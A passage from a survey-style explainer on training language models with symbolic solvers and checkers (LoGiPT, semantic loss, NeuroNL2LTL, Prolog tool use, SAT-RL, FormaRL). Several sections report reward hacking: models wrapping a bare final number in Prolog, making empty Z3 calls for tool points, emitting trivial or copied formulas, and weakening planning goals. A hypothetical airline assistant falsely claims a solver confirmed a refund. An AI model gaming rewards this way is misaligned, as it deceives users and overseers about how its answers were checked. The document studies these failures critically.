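Use rule 3:  Blue(x) ∧ Quiet(x) → Green(x)
Set x to:    Dave
New fact:    Green(Dave)
```

The model learns to write such a log directly from the English text. If the next question is whether Dave is not green, it checks the facts in its log and answers "false".

After this training, CodeLlama-13B scored 89.5% on ProofWriter, compared with 79.7% for Logic-LM using the much larger GPT-4. On PrOntoQA, a set of puzzles about invented creatures, the best LoGiPT model scored 96.4% and Logic-LM 83.2%, but GPT-4 with an ordinary chain of thought scored 98.8%. LoGiPT had an advantage over Logic-LM because it was trained on thousands of problems from the same two collections, while Logic-LM was given only a few examples in its prompt.

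The formal notation made a large difference to accuracy. When Feng and colleagues replaced the symbols in the logs with the English sentences they stood for, CodeLlama's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 52.3%, and that of two other models fell from about 81% to 66%. Leaving out the solver's failed attempts slightly improved accuracy for two of the models and reduced it for the third.

After training, the model runs without the solver. It generates a log that looks just like Pyke's, but it does so token by token and can list a "new fact" that doesn't follow from the rule. Someone could check the log by running the listed facts and rules through Pyke, but the system would then need the solver at run time, and the model's role would be to translate the problem into facts and rules for it.

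There is also some evidence that LoGiPT imitates Pyke imperfectly. ProofWriter mostly phrases its rules as "If someone is A, then they are B", while PrOntoQA prefers "Every A is B". Training on both collections together lowered accuracy on each. CodeLlama's accuracy on PrOntoQA, for example, fell from 95.6% to 87.0%. Feng and colleagues attributed the drop to the difference in phrasing. Mixing the phrasings in the training data helped the two CodeLlama models on ProofWriter but no model on PrOntoQA. Pyke never receives the English text, so phrasing cannot affect its derivations. LoGiPT reads the text and derives the answer in one pass, and its accuracy scores don't distinguish reading errors from derivation errors.

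*Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (2025) extends the idea to mathematics. It fine-tunes smaller models on plain-language accounts of what a symbolic tool did, so that they need no tool when they answer. Such accounts would be easier for a student to read than a LoGiPT log, but harder to check by machine. This kind of wording also did badly in Feng and colleagues' test. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) calls it unclear whether symbols or ordinary language make better training data. Yang and colleagues compare the whole approach to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, but with a symbolic program as the teacher. They list planners and search algorithms that have also been used as teachers.

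### A penalty for breaking a rule

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, added a term that is large when the outputs are likely to break a logical rule. Suppose a network gives a probability to each of several yes/no statements. Treat these probabilities as independent and add up the probabilities of all the truth assignments that satisfy the rule. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of this sum (up to a constant factor), and developers add it to the existing loss with a weight *w* of their choosing:

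```
semantic loss = −log( total probability of the assignments that satisfy the rule )
new loss      = existing loss + w × semantic loss
```

One example is the rule "A implies B", where A is "an albatross is a bird" and B is "an albatross is an animal". The network currently assigns a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B.

| A | B | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Yes |
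| True | False | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | No |
| False | True | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Yes |
| False | False | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | Yes |

The satisfying assignments have a total probability of 0.55, so the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. Raising the probability of B to 0.95 would reduce it to about 0.05, which is what the developers want. But lowering the probability of A to 0.1 also reduces the loss to about 0.05. The network then satisfies the rule by assigning a low probability to the statement that an albatross is a bird, and it has learned nothing about whether an albatross is an animal.

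Which way training goes depends on where the network starts. The slope of the loss is steeper for whichever of "A is true" and "B is false" the network holds less firmly. In the example that is "B is false", so the penalty would mostly raise B. If the network had started with 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, the penalty would mostly have lowered A. (Reasoning shortcuts, in which a system satisfies its rules while giving the symbols unintended meanings, are a related problem.)

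Adding the fact that A is true fixes this. The rule becomes "A, and A implies B", so only the first line of the table counts. The loss then starts at about 0.80, and lowering A to 0.1 would raise it to about 3.0. The rule therefore works best when combined with known facts.

Semantic loss was originally a way to learn from few labels. In a test on handwritten digits, the rule was that every image, labelled or not, shows exactly one of the ten digits. With 100 labelled images, adding semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty that used no logic and only favoured confident predictions reached 96.3%. When every image had a label, semantic loss made practically no difference.

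Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, apply semantic loss to a language model's beliefs. Because the model has no output for a statement such as "an albatross is a bird", they ask it "Is an albatross a bird?" and use the probability of "yes". These beliefs can be inconsistent. In their experiments, Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

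Their method goes through a list of rules, asks the model about every fact in a rule, computes the semantic loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The number of truth assignments doubles with each added fact, so a program first compiles each rule into a compact circuit that computes the sum without listing every assignment. On their data, compiling a rule and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. Their implication rule includes the known truth value of A, which closes the loophole in the albatross example.

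Calanzone and colleagues first compared their method with ConCoRD, a system that leaves the model unchanged and uses a solver at run time to change conflicting answers. Both methods used Macaw-Large, a small question-answering model, and BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts labelled true or false. Calanzone and colleagues trained on facts about seven things and tested on 85, withholding the training facts that appear only as conclusions of rules. The tuned model's answers satisfied 99% of the implications whose premise it labelled true, against 91% for ConCoRD. It also classified the facts more accurately (an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.91) and took about a third less time to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts scored an F1 of only 0.03, because most of the facts were false and the model learned to label nearly everything false. But when both kinds of training could use 75%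 of all the facts, including the conclusions, both satisfied 98% of the implications, so the rules helped most when direct evidence was scarce, as with the digits.

The next experiment used Llama 2. The table gives its F1 score on facts, how often it respected an implication whose premise was in fact true, how often it gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and an average that also includes three other measures.

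| Model | Facts | Implications | Negations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unchanged | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 70B, unchanged | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7B, penalty for broken implications | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 7B, penalty for broken negations | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 7B, penalty for both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

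The model trained with the implication penalty got the facts and implications almost completely right, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. It would have seemed highly logical if tested only on the rule it was trained on. Training on both rules fixed most of this problem and produced the best average, ahead of a model ten times the size, but accuracy on the facts fell from 0.98 to 0.75.

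Calanzone and colleagues advise developers to train on the rules they will need, or on all the rules if they are unsure which those are. They conclude that the method does not harm fluency, although the doubly trained model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose from 52 to 62. The learning transferred only partly. After training on six broad classes, such as dogs and cars, the model became better at inferring what holds for subclasses, and its average score rose from 0.53 to 0.65. But its score for reasoning backwards, from the absence of a conclusion to the absence of its premise, fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

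As with the model tuned on patients' knowledge graphs, only adjusted weights remain after training. A user can question the model and check its answers for contradictions, but cannot look up the facts or rules behind them.

The method also needs questions with yes/no answers. In free text, a rule such as "never be abusive" covers too many possible strings to add up their probabilities. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) approximates the sum using only texts close to one the model has just generated. This made GPT-2 less toxic, but the approximation holds only near that one sample.

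### Rewarding outputs that pass a check

Semantic loss has to be smooth so that the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the model's weights would affect it. Most solvers return only a yes-or-no answer, which isn't smooth. Reinforcement learning can still use that answer because it only needs a score for each output.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, train a translator in this way. It turns engineering requirements into linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time. Given "whenever the car detects an obstacle, the sensor must eventually calibrate", the model first writes a half-formal sentence, "always, if q, then eventually s", and a fixed program converts this into the formula G(q → F s). A checker called Spot then tests whether the formula contradicts itself and whether it is trivial, meaning true whatever happens. If the sentence or formula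 fails, a repair program tries to mend it with as few edits as possible. The reward has three terms:

```
reward = α × (1 if the sentence parses, otherwise 0)
       + β × (1 if the formula is neither contradictory nor trivial, otherwise 0)
       − γ × (number of repair edits)
```

The weights α, β and γ balance the terms. With reinforcement learning, the share of translations logically equivalent to the reference formula rose from 18.2% to 27.8%. This 9.6-point gain was the largest from any step that Quansah and Bonnah added to ordinary supervised training on the finished design. However, the test removed the whole reinforcement stage, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than from Spot's results.

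The reward doesn't measure whether the formula has the same meaning as the requirement. A model that answered every requirement with "eventually, p" would get the full reward. Supervised training beforehand trains the model to write relevant formulas, and the reward then discourages incoherent ones. Even so, 71.6% of the system's errors, or about half of all its outputs, were coherent, non-trivial formulas with the wrong meaning. The most common mistake was misjudging an operator's scope, for instance by writing "if p holds until q, then r" instead of "p holds until q implies r", both of which Spot accepts.

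Unlike LoGiPT, this system still uses its checker when it runs. Spot tests each new formula, and the system withholds those that fail and cannot be repaired. Engineers can read the half-formal sentence and the formula, but they cannot see why the model chose them.

In *LogicReward*, Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025) use a checker to select training examples. They collected eight answers to each of about 6,000 problems, with every step stating its premises and what follows from them. Each step gets two scores. The first measures how closely the premises match the original text. For the second, a language model translates the step for Isabelle, a theorem prover, which gives it 1 if the inference is valid and 0 if not. If the translation is malformed, the second score is instead the probability that the language model gave to its own words. The total combines these scores, averaged over the steps,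 with whether the final answer is right. The highest-scoring answer to each problem is used for fine-tuning, and a further stage trains the model to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

Isabelle rejected many sound steps because they left out an assumption, such as that a dad is a father. A language model therefore adds the missing assumptions, and for some answers it keeps revising them until Isabelle accepts the step or it runs out of attempts. Sound steps can then pass, but the model could also add whatever assumption an unsound step needs.

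Across eight benchmarks, mean accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 81.2% to 86.9% for Qwen3-8B. These are plain means of the published scores. The averages printed beside those scores are different, rising from 60.4% to 71.4% for Llama and from 82.3% to 85.5% for Qwen. The same Llama model reached 67.3% when a trained neural scorer chose the examples, so Isabelle's advantage over the scorer was about 1.5 points by this calculation, compared with 5.4 using the printed averages.

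Xu, Fei and colleagues also judged by hand whether the reasoning behind 100 correct answers was sound. Their tuned model scored 11 percentage points higher than the original Qwen3-8B and 25 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-8B. They tested soundness, though they describe the result as greater faithfulness. Isabelle is not used after training, so the user sees unchecked numbered steps.

Several systems from 2026 use a symbolic checker during reinforcement learning to score individual steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* introduces SPRING, which gives a step credit only if a solver finds that it is valid, is consistent with the reasoning so far and does not already follow from earlier accepted steps. Without the last condition, a model could earn credit by restating what it had already shown. SPRING outperformed the best method trained on final answers alone by up to 15.4 points on logic-grid puzzles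 and 11.4 points on law-school questions. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* uses formal checks during both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its models with 7 and 14 billion parameters outperformed strong baselines by an average of 10.4% and 14.2%, respectively.

PROOF-R1, from *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), gives the user more to check, because its models learn to write each step as a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on and the logical rule that connects them. Suppose managers and engineers both have access to a building, and Alex is an engineer but not a manager. A model might write that Alex lacks access because Alex is not a manager, which sounds reasonable but follows from no valid rule. PROOF-R1's format requires the model to name a rule, so a checker can reject the step. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning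 via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) takes a similar approach for problems in first-order logic. Users can still check such traces after training, but they have to run a checker to do so.

### Symbolic operations inside the network

The reasoner can also become part of the network. In *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023), a language model reads a story and assigns probabilities to family relationships, and a symbolic module combines these by rules to reach conclusions, such as that Anne is Dorothy's niece. The module is differentiable, so training can calculate how slight changes in the probabilities would change the conclusion, and can use an error in the conclusion to correct the language model's reading of the story. A language model also proposes some of the rules, which training then tunes, and a semantic loss penalises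 impossible family trees. The relationships and rules remain readable when the finished system runs, so it resembles DeepProbLog more than LoGiPT.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations*, place the symbolic step in the middle of the language model. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes on a list of numbers called a hidden state. Dhanraj and Eliasmith convert this into another list that behaves like a structured set of symbols. Every digit and every place (ones, tens, hundreds) has its own vector, and an operation called binding, written ⊛, joins two vectors into a new one of the same length. The number 842 is then a sum of three bound pairs:

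```
842 = hundreds ⊛ 8  +  tens ⊛ 4  +  ones ⊛ 2
```

To find the hundreds digit, a program binds this sum with an approximate inverse of "hundreds". The result is a noisy version of the vector for 8, so the program compares it with the vectors for all ten digits to identify the digit. A whole question such as "What is 910 mod 842?" (the remainder when 910 is divided by 842) can be encoded in one vector in the same way, with extra labels for the first number, the second number and the type of problem.

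The procedure has four steps, all at layer 17 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B:

1. A trained encoder turns the hidden state into a symbolic vector.
2. A program looks up the type of problem. If it is unlike every type in the training data, the model carries on as usual.
3. Otherwise the program reads off the two numbers, and an ordinary Python function for that type calculates the answer, here 68.
4. A trained decoder turns the answer back into a hidden state. The model continues with an equal mix of this state and the original one.

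The decoder needs extra training because the later layers normally receive a representation of the problem, and a ready-made solution can disrupt them.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith tested the method on arithmetic and bit-manipulation problems with numbers of up to three digits. They report that it solved on average 24.5 times as many problems as chain of thought and conventional fine-tuning. For the ratio to be that high, the other methods must have solved about 4% or fewer of at least one type of problem. The method's average cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, was 83% lower. Since a Python function does the arithmetic, these results mainly show that the encoder can recover the numbers and the operation from the hidden state, and that the model can use the answer it gets back.

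A user could in principle inspect quite a lot here: the numbers and operation that the encoder found, the function and its result. But this is not a complete explanation of the model's output. Half of the mixed state comes from the model's own computation, and the remaining layers could still turn 68 into something else. The method also covers only rules that somebody has written as a function, with inputs that the encoder has learned to recognise. For the amoxicillin question, the encoder would have to find a patient's drug reactions in a hidden state, which is a much less tidy task than finding three digits. (Logic gate networks go further and build the whole network out of logical operations.)

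### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

Training with derivations, penalties or rewards makes a model's outputs more likely to follow a rule but does not guarantee that they will. Calanzone and colleagues' Llama 2 model, trained with both penalties, still broke about a quarter of the implications whose premise it accepted. Further training might reduce that share, but a patient who asks about a drug still cannot tell whether the answer is one of the failures.

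A check at run time gives an assurance that does not depend on how well the model has learned its task. In NeuroNL2LTL, Spot rejects any formula that contradicts itself. The assurance covers only the property that the checker tests, so many of the formulas that pass are still wrong. It may also cover only the answers that the solver processes together. Calanzone and colleagues point out that a system like ConCoRD can make one batch of answers consistent and then contradict it in the next.

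Yang and colleagues write that symbolic structure inside a network keeps the knowledge in use during both training and inference. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system, however, uses the rule only when the program recognises the type of problem, and even then the rule supplies just half of one hidden state. To enforce the rule, the system would have to output the function's result or at least compare the final answer with it.

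Developers can combine training with a run-time check, since training reduces the number of failures and the check catches some of those that remain. Calanzone and colleagues expect that adding an external solver would make their tuned models even more consistent. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) train a model to call a solver on its own.

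## What happens when a model is trained to use a separate solver?

A developer can train a language model to call a solver and then keep the solver in the finished system. Such a system is both integrated and separate, because the solver is used in training but remains a separate program at run time. Each call contains a program that someone can read and run again. What the training rewards strongly affects how much these programs explain, and in one experiment most of them explained almost nothing.

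### Teaching a small model to write Prolog

Mellgren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They started from a version that pairs each problem with a Prolog program. Running these programs exposed 14 wrong answers in the original dataset. The researchers trained the model on 1,750 problems and took most of their measurements on another 375.

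The training method, group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose four answers score 2, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 1.5, so training makes the two better answers more probable and the other two less probable. If one of the better answers computes the result in Prolog and the other only states it, training reinforces both equally.

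Mellgren and colleagues tried four prompts, all of which ask for some reasoning in English followed by a Prolog program:

- The minimal prompt gives a short template for the program.
- The structured prompt asks for numbered steps and for predicates (named facts or relations, such as `total(60)`) where the program needs them.
- The declarative prompt requires a named predicate for every number in the problem.
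- The reflective prompt is the structured one with an added instruction to review the reasoning before writing the program.

They combined each prompt with three sets of rewards. The correctness set gives 2 points for the right number, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for a program that runs without producing a number, plus some points for Prolog syntax and layout. The similarity set adds points for resembling the reference program. The structure set also adds points for each extra predicate and each arithmetic constraint, up to a limit. If a program simply assigns a number as its answer, it keeps a fifth of its structure points. During training, this set also raises the weight of correctness from 15% of the total to 45%.

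The trained model can run in four modes. In single-try mode, it writes one program. In multiple-try mode, it writes up to 20 independent programs and stops at the first that outputs a number, even if the number is wrong. In the two "agentic" modes, the model calls Prolog while working on the answer, receives the result and can revise its program, for up to 20 turns. One of these modes keeps the whole conversation, and the other starts a new one when the model gets stuck.

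Besides accuracy, Mellgren and colleagues measured structural validity and semantic similarity. A program is structurally valid if it has at least one predicate besides `solve`, which returns the answer, and at least one arithmetic constraint. Semantic similarity measures how closely the program resembles the reference program, on the theory that familiar names make a program easier to audit. The table gives the multiple-try results in per cent.

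| Prompt | Rewards | Accuracy | Structural validity | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Correctness | 85.33 | 0.27 | 2.13 |
| Minimal | Structure | 82.93 | 0.00 | 9.33 |
| Structured | Correctness | 89.87 | 1.60 | 8.27 |
| Structured | Structure | 83.73 | 89.60 | 40.00 |
| Declarative | Correctness | 66.93 | 94.67 | 59.73 |
| Declarative | Structure | 62.40 | 90.40 | 62.67 |
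| Reflective | Correctness | 88.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |
| Reflective | Structure | 87.73 | 91.47 | 26.13 |

### Right answers from empty programs

The most accurate combination, at 89.87%, produced structurally valid programs only 1.60% of the time. When Mellgren and colleagues read its output, they found that the model mostly reasoned in English and used Prolog as a wrapper for the final figure. In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has already baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the rest, and tomorrow she will bake a third of what is then left. The model worked through this correctly in English, and apart from a line that loads a library, its program was:

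```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

Prolog runs this and returns 10, as it would have returned 11 if the model had made a mistake. An auditable program for the same problem might look like this:

```
total(60).
already_baked(1/2).
baked_today(1/2).
baked_tomorrow(1/3).

solve(Left) :-
    total(T), already_baked(P), baked_today(Q), baked_tomorrow(R),
    { Left = T * (1 - P) * (1 - Q) * (1 - R) }.
```

Here the answer depends on the facts, so if Louise plans to bake half of the remaining cakes tomorrow instead of a third, changing one line gives the new answer. A reader who knows Prolog can also find mistakes. Given the declarative prompt, the model wrote a program to calculate how much of his wages a man called Walter saves for school, but it capitalised his name. Prolog treats capitalised words as variables, so the program states that everyone works five days a week. This does no harm in a problem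 with one worker, but it could give wrong results with two.

If an airline trained its assistant on correct answers alone, the assistant might write a program that just states that Ana's fare is refundable, have the solver run it, and tell her that the solver had confirmed her refund. The explanation would then be the English reasoning that came before the program, which has the same weaknesses as any other chain of thought.

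Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the reward was meant to encourage symbolic reasoning but checked little more than the final number. That seems right, but the prompts also contributed. The template in the minimal prompt is a wrapper with a slot for the final number, and under that prompt even the structure rewards produced no valid programs. The error message in the agentic modes shows the same template. In one logged case, the model first wrote separate predicates for the numbers of dogs, cats and bunnies among 36 pets. After the program failed and the error message came back, the model replaced it with a single line that subtracts 25% and 50% of 36 from 36. On the multiple-choice questions that tested how well the training transfers, the prompt asked for a program that just sets X to the number of the chosen option.

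The pets example also shows a weakness in the measure. The final program counts as structurally invalid because its only predicate is `solve`, but its arithmetic is easy to follow. The 1.60% figure therefore probably understates how many of the programs a person could check.

### How much accuracy does structure cost?

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. In their results table, structural validity under the declarative prompt was slightly lower with the structure rewards than with the correctness rewards, at 42.40% versus 49.60% in single-try mode and 90.40% versus 94.67% in multiple-try mode. Their text instead describes a rise from 49.60% with the correctness rewards to 94.67% with the structure rewards, and cites it as evidence that rewards can improve structure, but the table lists both figures under the correctness rewards. The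 declarative prompt already requires named facts, which may be why rewarding them did not help.

The rewards did raise structural validity under the structured and reflective prompts, from under 2% to about 90%. Under the structured prompt, accuracy fell by about 6 points in multiple-try mode and 21 in single-try mode. Under the reflective prompt, it fell by 0.8 points (three problems out of 375) in multiple-try mode and 2.4 points in single-try mode. The drops under the reflective prompt are small enough that they could easily be chance, so a model may be able to write readable programs with almost no loss of accuracy.

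The declarative prompt scored more than 20 points below the structured prompt with either set of rewards in the table. Its programs were more complicated and gave more wrong answers, and 11–16% of its failed attempts left a variable without a value. Much of the apparent trade-off comes from this one demanding prompt rather than from rewarding structure itself.

Mellgren and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train the same model to imitate the reference programs, using the structured prompt. In multiple-try mode, 66.13% of its programs were structurally valid, but only 65.07% of its answers were right. Reinforcement learning with the correctness rewards gave accuracy almost 25 points higher, but hardly any of the programs were structurally valid.

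A model also probably doesn't need Prolog for problems this easy. On the official GSM8K test, the trained model scored at most 80.21%, while Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family, has a published score of 91.6%. The main reason to use Prolog here is to get a program that people can check, and a wrapper defeats that purpose.

Other researchers have seen the same behaviour. In *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues used the same training method and collection of problems with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Some of their models' programs also contained only the final value, and this hard-coding was common among the smaller models. The behaviour also occurs outside logic. According to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that could zoom in on images but was rewarded only for accuracy often skipped the tool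 or zoomed in once with little effect on its answer.

### Rewarding the right formula

Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, reward a model for giving the solver the right formula. Their training has three stages:

1. A program fills in templates to create 1,260 training examples. These cover 16 kinds of problem, such as sudoku and route planning, and each comes with a working solver program.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model the basics of calling a solver.
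3. Reinforcement learning then uses 1,575 puzzles from a collection called SATBench, each of which asks whether a list of conditions can all be true. The model can call a solver several times and read its output. The training picks one of five solver packages at random for each puzzle, so that the model learns to use them all.

Sun and Meel illustrate what a formula is by asking how many ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and boxes of six. If *x* is the number of boxes of four and *y* the number of boxes of six, the formula is 4x + 6y = 50, where neither number can be negative. A solver finds four solutions for (x, y): (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1).

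The reward in the third stage is the sum of four terms:

```
format:       0.1 if a program can find the final answer in the output
correctness:  1 if the answer is right, 0 for "I don't know",
              slightly less than -1 if it is wrong
tool:         0.1 if the last solver call runs and uses the assigned solver
equivalence:  1 if the formula in that call is equivalent to the true one
```

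The penalty for wrong answers means that guessing on a yes/no question is worse on average than answering "I don't know".

For the equivalence term, Z3 searches for values that satisfy one formula but not the other. If there are none, the two formulas are equivalent:

```
(model's formula ∧ ¬true formula) ∨ (¬model's formula ∧ true formula)
must be unsatisfiable
```

The training applies this test only to the yes/no puzzles, but the widget problem illustrates what the test adds. Suppose the model mixes up the box sizes and writes 6x + 4y = 50. This equation also has four solutions, so the answer would still be right. But the model would not get the equivalence reward, because x = 2 and y = 7 satisfy the correct formula and not the model's. It would get the reward for 2x + 3y = 25, which has exactly the same solutions as the correct formula.

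### What the equivalence reward achieved

Sun and Meel tested the trained models on 525 unseen SATBench puzzles and on Enigmata, a collection of 1,901 puzzles of 36 kinds that the reinforcement learning had not used. They compared SAT-RL with ReTool, a training method that lets the model use tools but doesn't reward it for choosing a solver or writing an equivalent formula. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

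| Model | SATBench | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before this training | 14.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with ReTool | 83.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SAT-RL | 97.2 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0 | 70.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0 | 72.5 |

The starting figure of 14.1% exaggerates the improvement on SATBench, because fewer than a fifth of the original model's responses contained an answer in the required format. The comparison with ReTool is more informative. On Enigmata, SAT-RL scored 12 points higher than ReTool overall. It solved every code-breaking puzzle, compared with 77.5% for ReTool, but the two were practically equal on the logic puzzles (82.8% and 83.3%). On a mathematics competition, SAT-RL's accuracy was 88.3%, slightly above the original model's 86.7%.

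To measure what the equivalence reward contributed, Sun and Meel trained the 9B model without it. Accuracy on SATBench fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of solver calls with an equivalent formula fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. Some calls were an even emptier form of the wrapper. They only imported Z3 and printed a message confirming the import, which was enough to earn the 0.1 points for a working call. Leaving out the supervised stage lowered accuracy more, to 54.9%.

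The equivalence reward improved both accuracy and the formulas, whereas structure rewards lowered the Prolog model's accuracy somewhat. One likely reason is that a correct formula leads the solver to the correct answer, while an extra predicate does not. The difficulty of the puzzles probably matters too. A model can do school arithmetic in English and then put the result in a Prolog program, but SATBench puzzles have up to 50 conditions, and checking whether they can all be true may take a long search. Even without the equivalence reward, four fifths of the formulas were equivalent, so most of the calls were not empty.

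*Sequent-Prover* (2026) also reports fewer empty programs after training. Its method keeps examples that the solver has checked and trains the model to prefer successful attempts to failed ones. This training most helped models that could already use a solver but did so inconsistently.

Equivalence still doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In one of Sun and Meel's examples, a puzzle has four conditions about experiments by Anna, Ben and Clara. The model left out the only condition that mentions Anna, and it received the full reward because the other three conditions imply the missing one. The omission is logically correct, but anyone checking how the system handled Anna's condition would find nothing about it in the solver call.

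The equivalence reward has a more serious problem with puzzles whose conditions cannot all be true. All contradictions are equivalent to each other, so the reward cannot distinguish a faithful translation from an arbitrary contradiction such as "p and not p", which would also lead to the right answer. Sun and Meel report no case of a model exploiting this, and a model would first have to work out that the puzzle has no solution.

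None of the four terms checks whether the final answer agrees with the solver's output, either. Since accuracy (97.2%) was higher than the rate of equivalent formulas (94.0%), the model must have answered some questions correctly without producing an equivalent formula.

### Where would the true formula come from?

The structure reward only counts predicates and constraints, so it can score a program for any question but does not measure whether they are the right ones. With the declarative prompt and the correctness rewards, about 95% of the programs were structurally valid, but almost a third of the answers were wrong. The equivalence reward checks the content, but it requires a correct formula for comparison and a record of what each variable stands for.

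*SATBench* (Wei, Wu et al., 2025) supplies both. A program first generates a random formula, and GPT-4o then makes up a story to fit it, so the correct formula is known before the text exists. For example, a variable might stand for "Alice performs in jazz", and its negation becomes the condition that Alice does not perform in jazz.

Wei and colleagues checked 100 puzzles by hand and found that 97% of the conditions matched the formula. In one mismatch, the formula meant that if Dr Brown gets project 0, Dr Brown also gets project 1, but the text read "if Dr Brown is *not* assigned project 0". A model that translated such a sentence accurately could lose the equivalence reward.

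Real questions start with English text rather than a formula. The airline has a contract in English, and the assistant would not need to translate it if a correct formula already existed. Experts could write formulas for a set of training examples, but this is expensive, and they may disagree about what a clause means. *AIProver* (2026), which trains a model to translate mathematical research into Lean, also needs reference translations because it bases the reward on comparing each of the model's translations with a reference version.

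Developers could instead train on artificial puzzles and hope that the skill carries over to ordinary text. The model's answers on Enigmata are encouraging, but Enigmata has no reference formulas, and Sun and Meel report only answer accuracy there. These results don't show whether the model's formulas were still correct outside SATBench, and an explanation depends on correct formulas.

Another option is to have a language model judge whether the formula matches the text. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards a translation into Lean only if Lean accepts it and a language model finds it consistent with the original problem. Without the judge, the model being trained learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement every time, and without the Lean check it copied the English text into its output. With both, the share of undergraduate-level problems it translated successfully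 rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. *ReForm* (2025) uses the same two conditions and also rewards the model for criticising its own drafts accurately.

The judge makes mistakes, however. On that undergraduate material, Huang and colleagues' main judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 76.8% of the correct translations and rejected 93.5% of the deliberately corrupted ones. It did better on school-level problems (88.5% and 98.6%). A reward of this kind therefore depends partly on another language model's judgments, and the trained model can pick up that model's errors.

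Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, tried to train a model without reference formulas or an outside judge. The model translates planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into formulas for a planner, a program that searches for a plan. When they rewarded the model only for formulas the planner could solve, 35.7% of the solvable formulas misrepresented the problem, most often by weakening the goal. The figure for GPT-4o without any such training was 20.4%.

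They then trained a single model to write formulas, predict whether the planner would solve them, and repair those that failed. The share of solvable formulas that misrepresented the problem fell to 6.4%. The reason this worked so well is unclear, since the planner was still the only outside source of feedback and never receives the original text. The paper's figures for the version without the prediction role also seem to conflict. For one set of problems, one table lists no successes for this version, while another lists 13% faithful successes. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on this method in place of a known formula.

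## What does a symbolic explanation explain, and what does it leave out?

Once a solver has a formula, its output can help answer several questions about a conclusion. The table shows four of them, using Ana's fare as an example.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why this conclusion? | A proof, or the rules and facts used | The fare is refundable because it is flexible, Ana bought it 72 hours ahead, and the airline refunds such fares. |
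| Why not another? | A counterexample or a missing premise | If nobody recorded when Ana bought the fare, a refund doesn't follow, because she might have bought it 10 hours ahead. |
| What would change it? | An altered premise | If Ana had bought the fare 20 hours ahead, the rule would not make it refundable. |
| Where did the facts come from? | Source records | The time of purchase comes from the booking system, and the 24-hour limit from the airline's contract. |

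Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A proof may give only one of several sufficient reasons, so it doesn't tell Ana whether she would have lost the refund if she had bought the fare later. To find out, the system has to rerun the solver with that premise changed. Source records don't come from the solver, so people or programs have to store them with the facts.

Solvers also differ in what they can do. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) covers systems that use the kind of logic programming that Clingo runs. One variant, s(CASP), works backwards from the query and can generate a justification for its answer.

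### How far back the trace goes

All of these explanations start from facts already expressed as symbols. When a system reads text or images, a neural network must first produce those symbols. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument about explanations on this division between producing symbols and reasoning with them.

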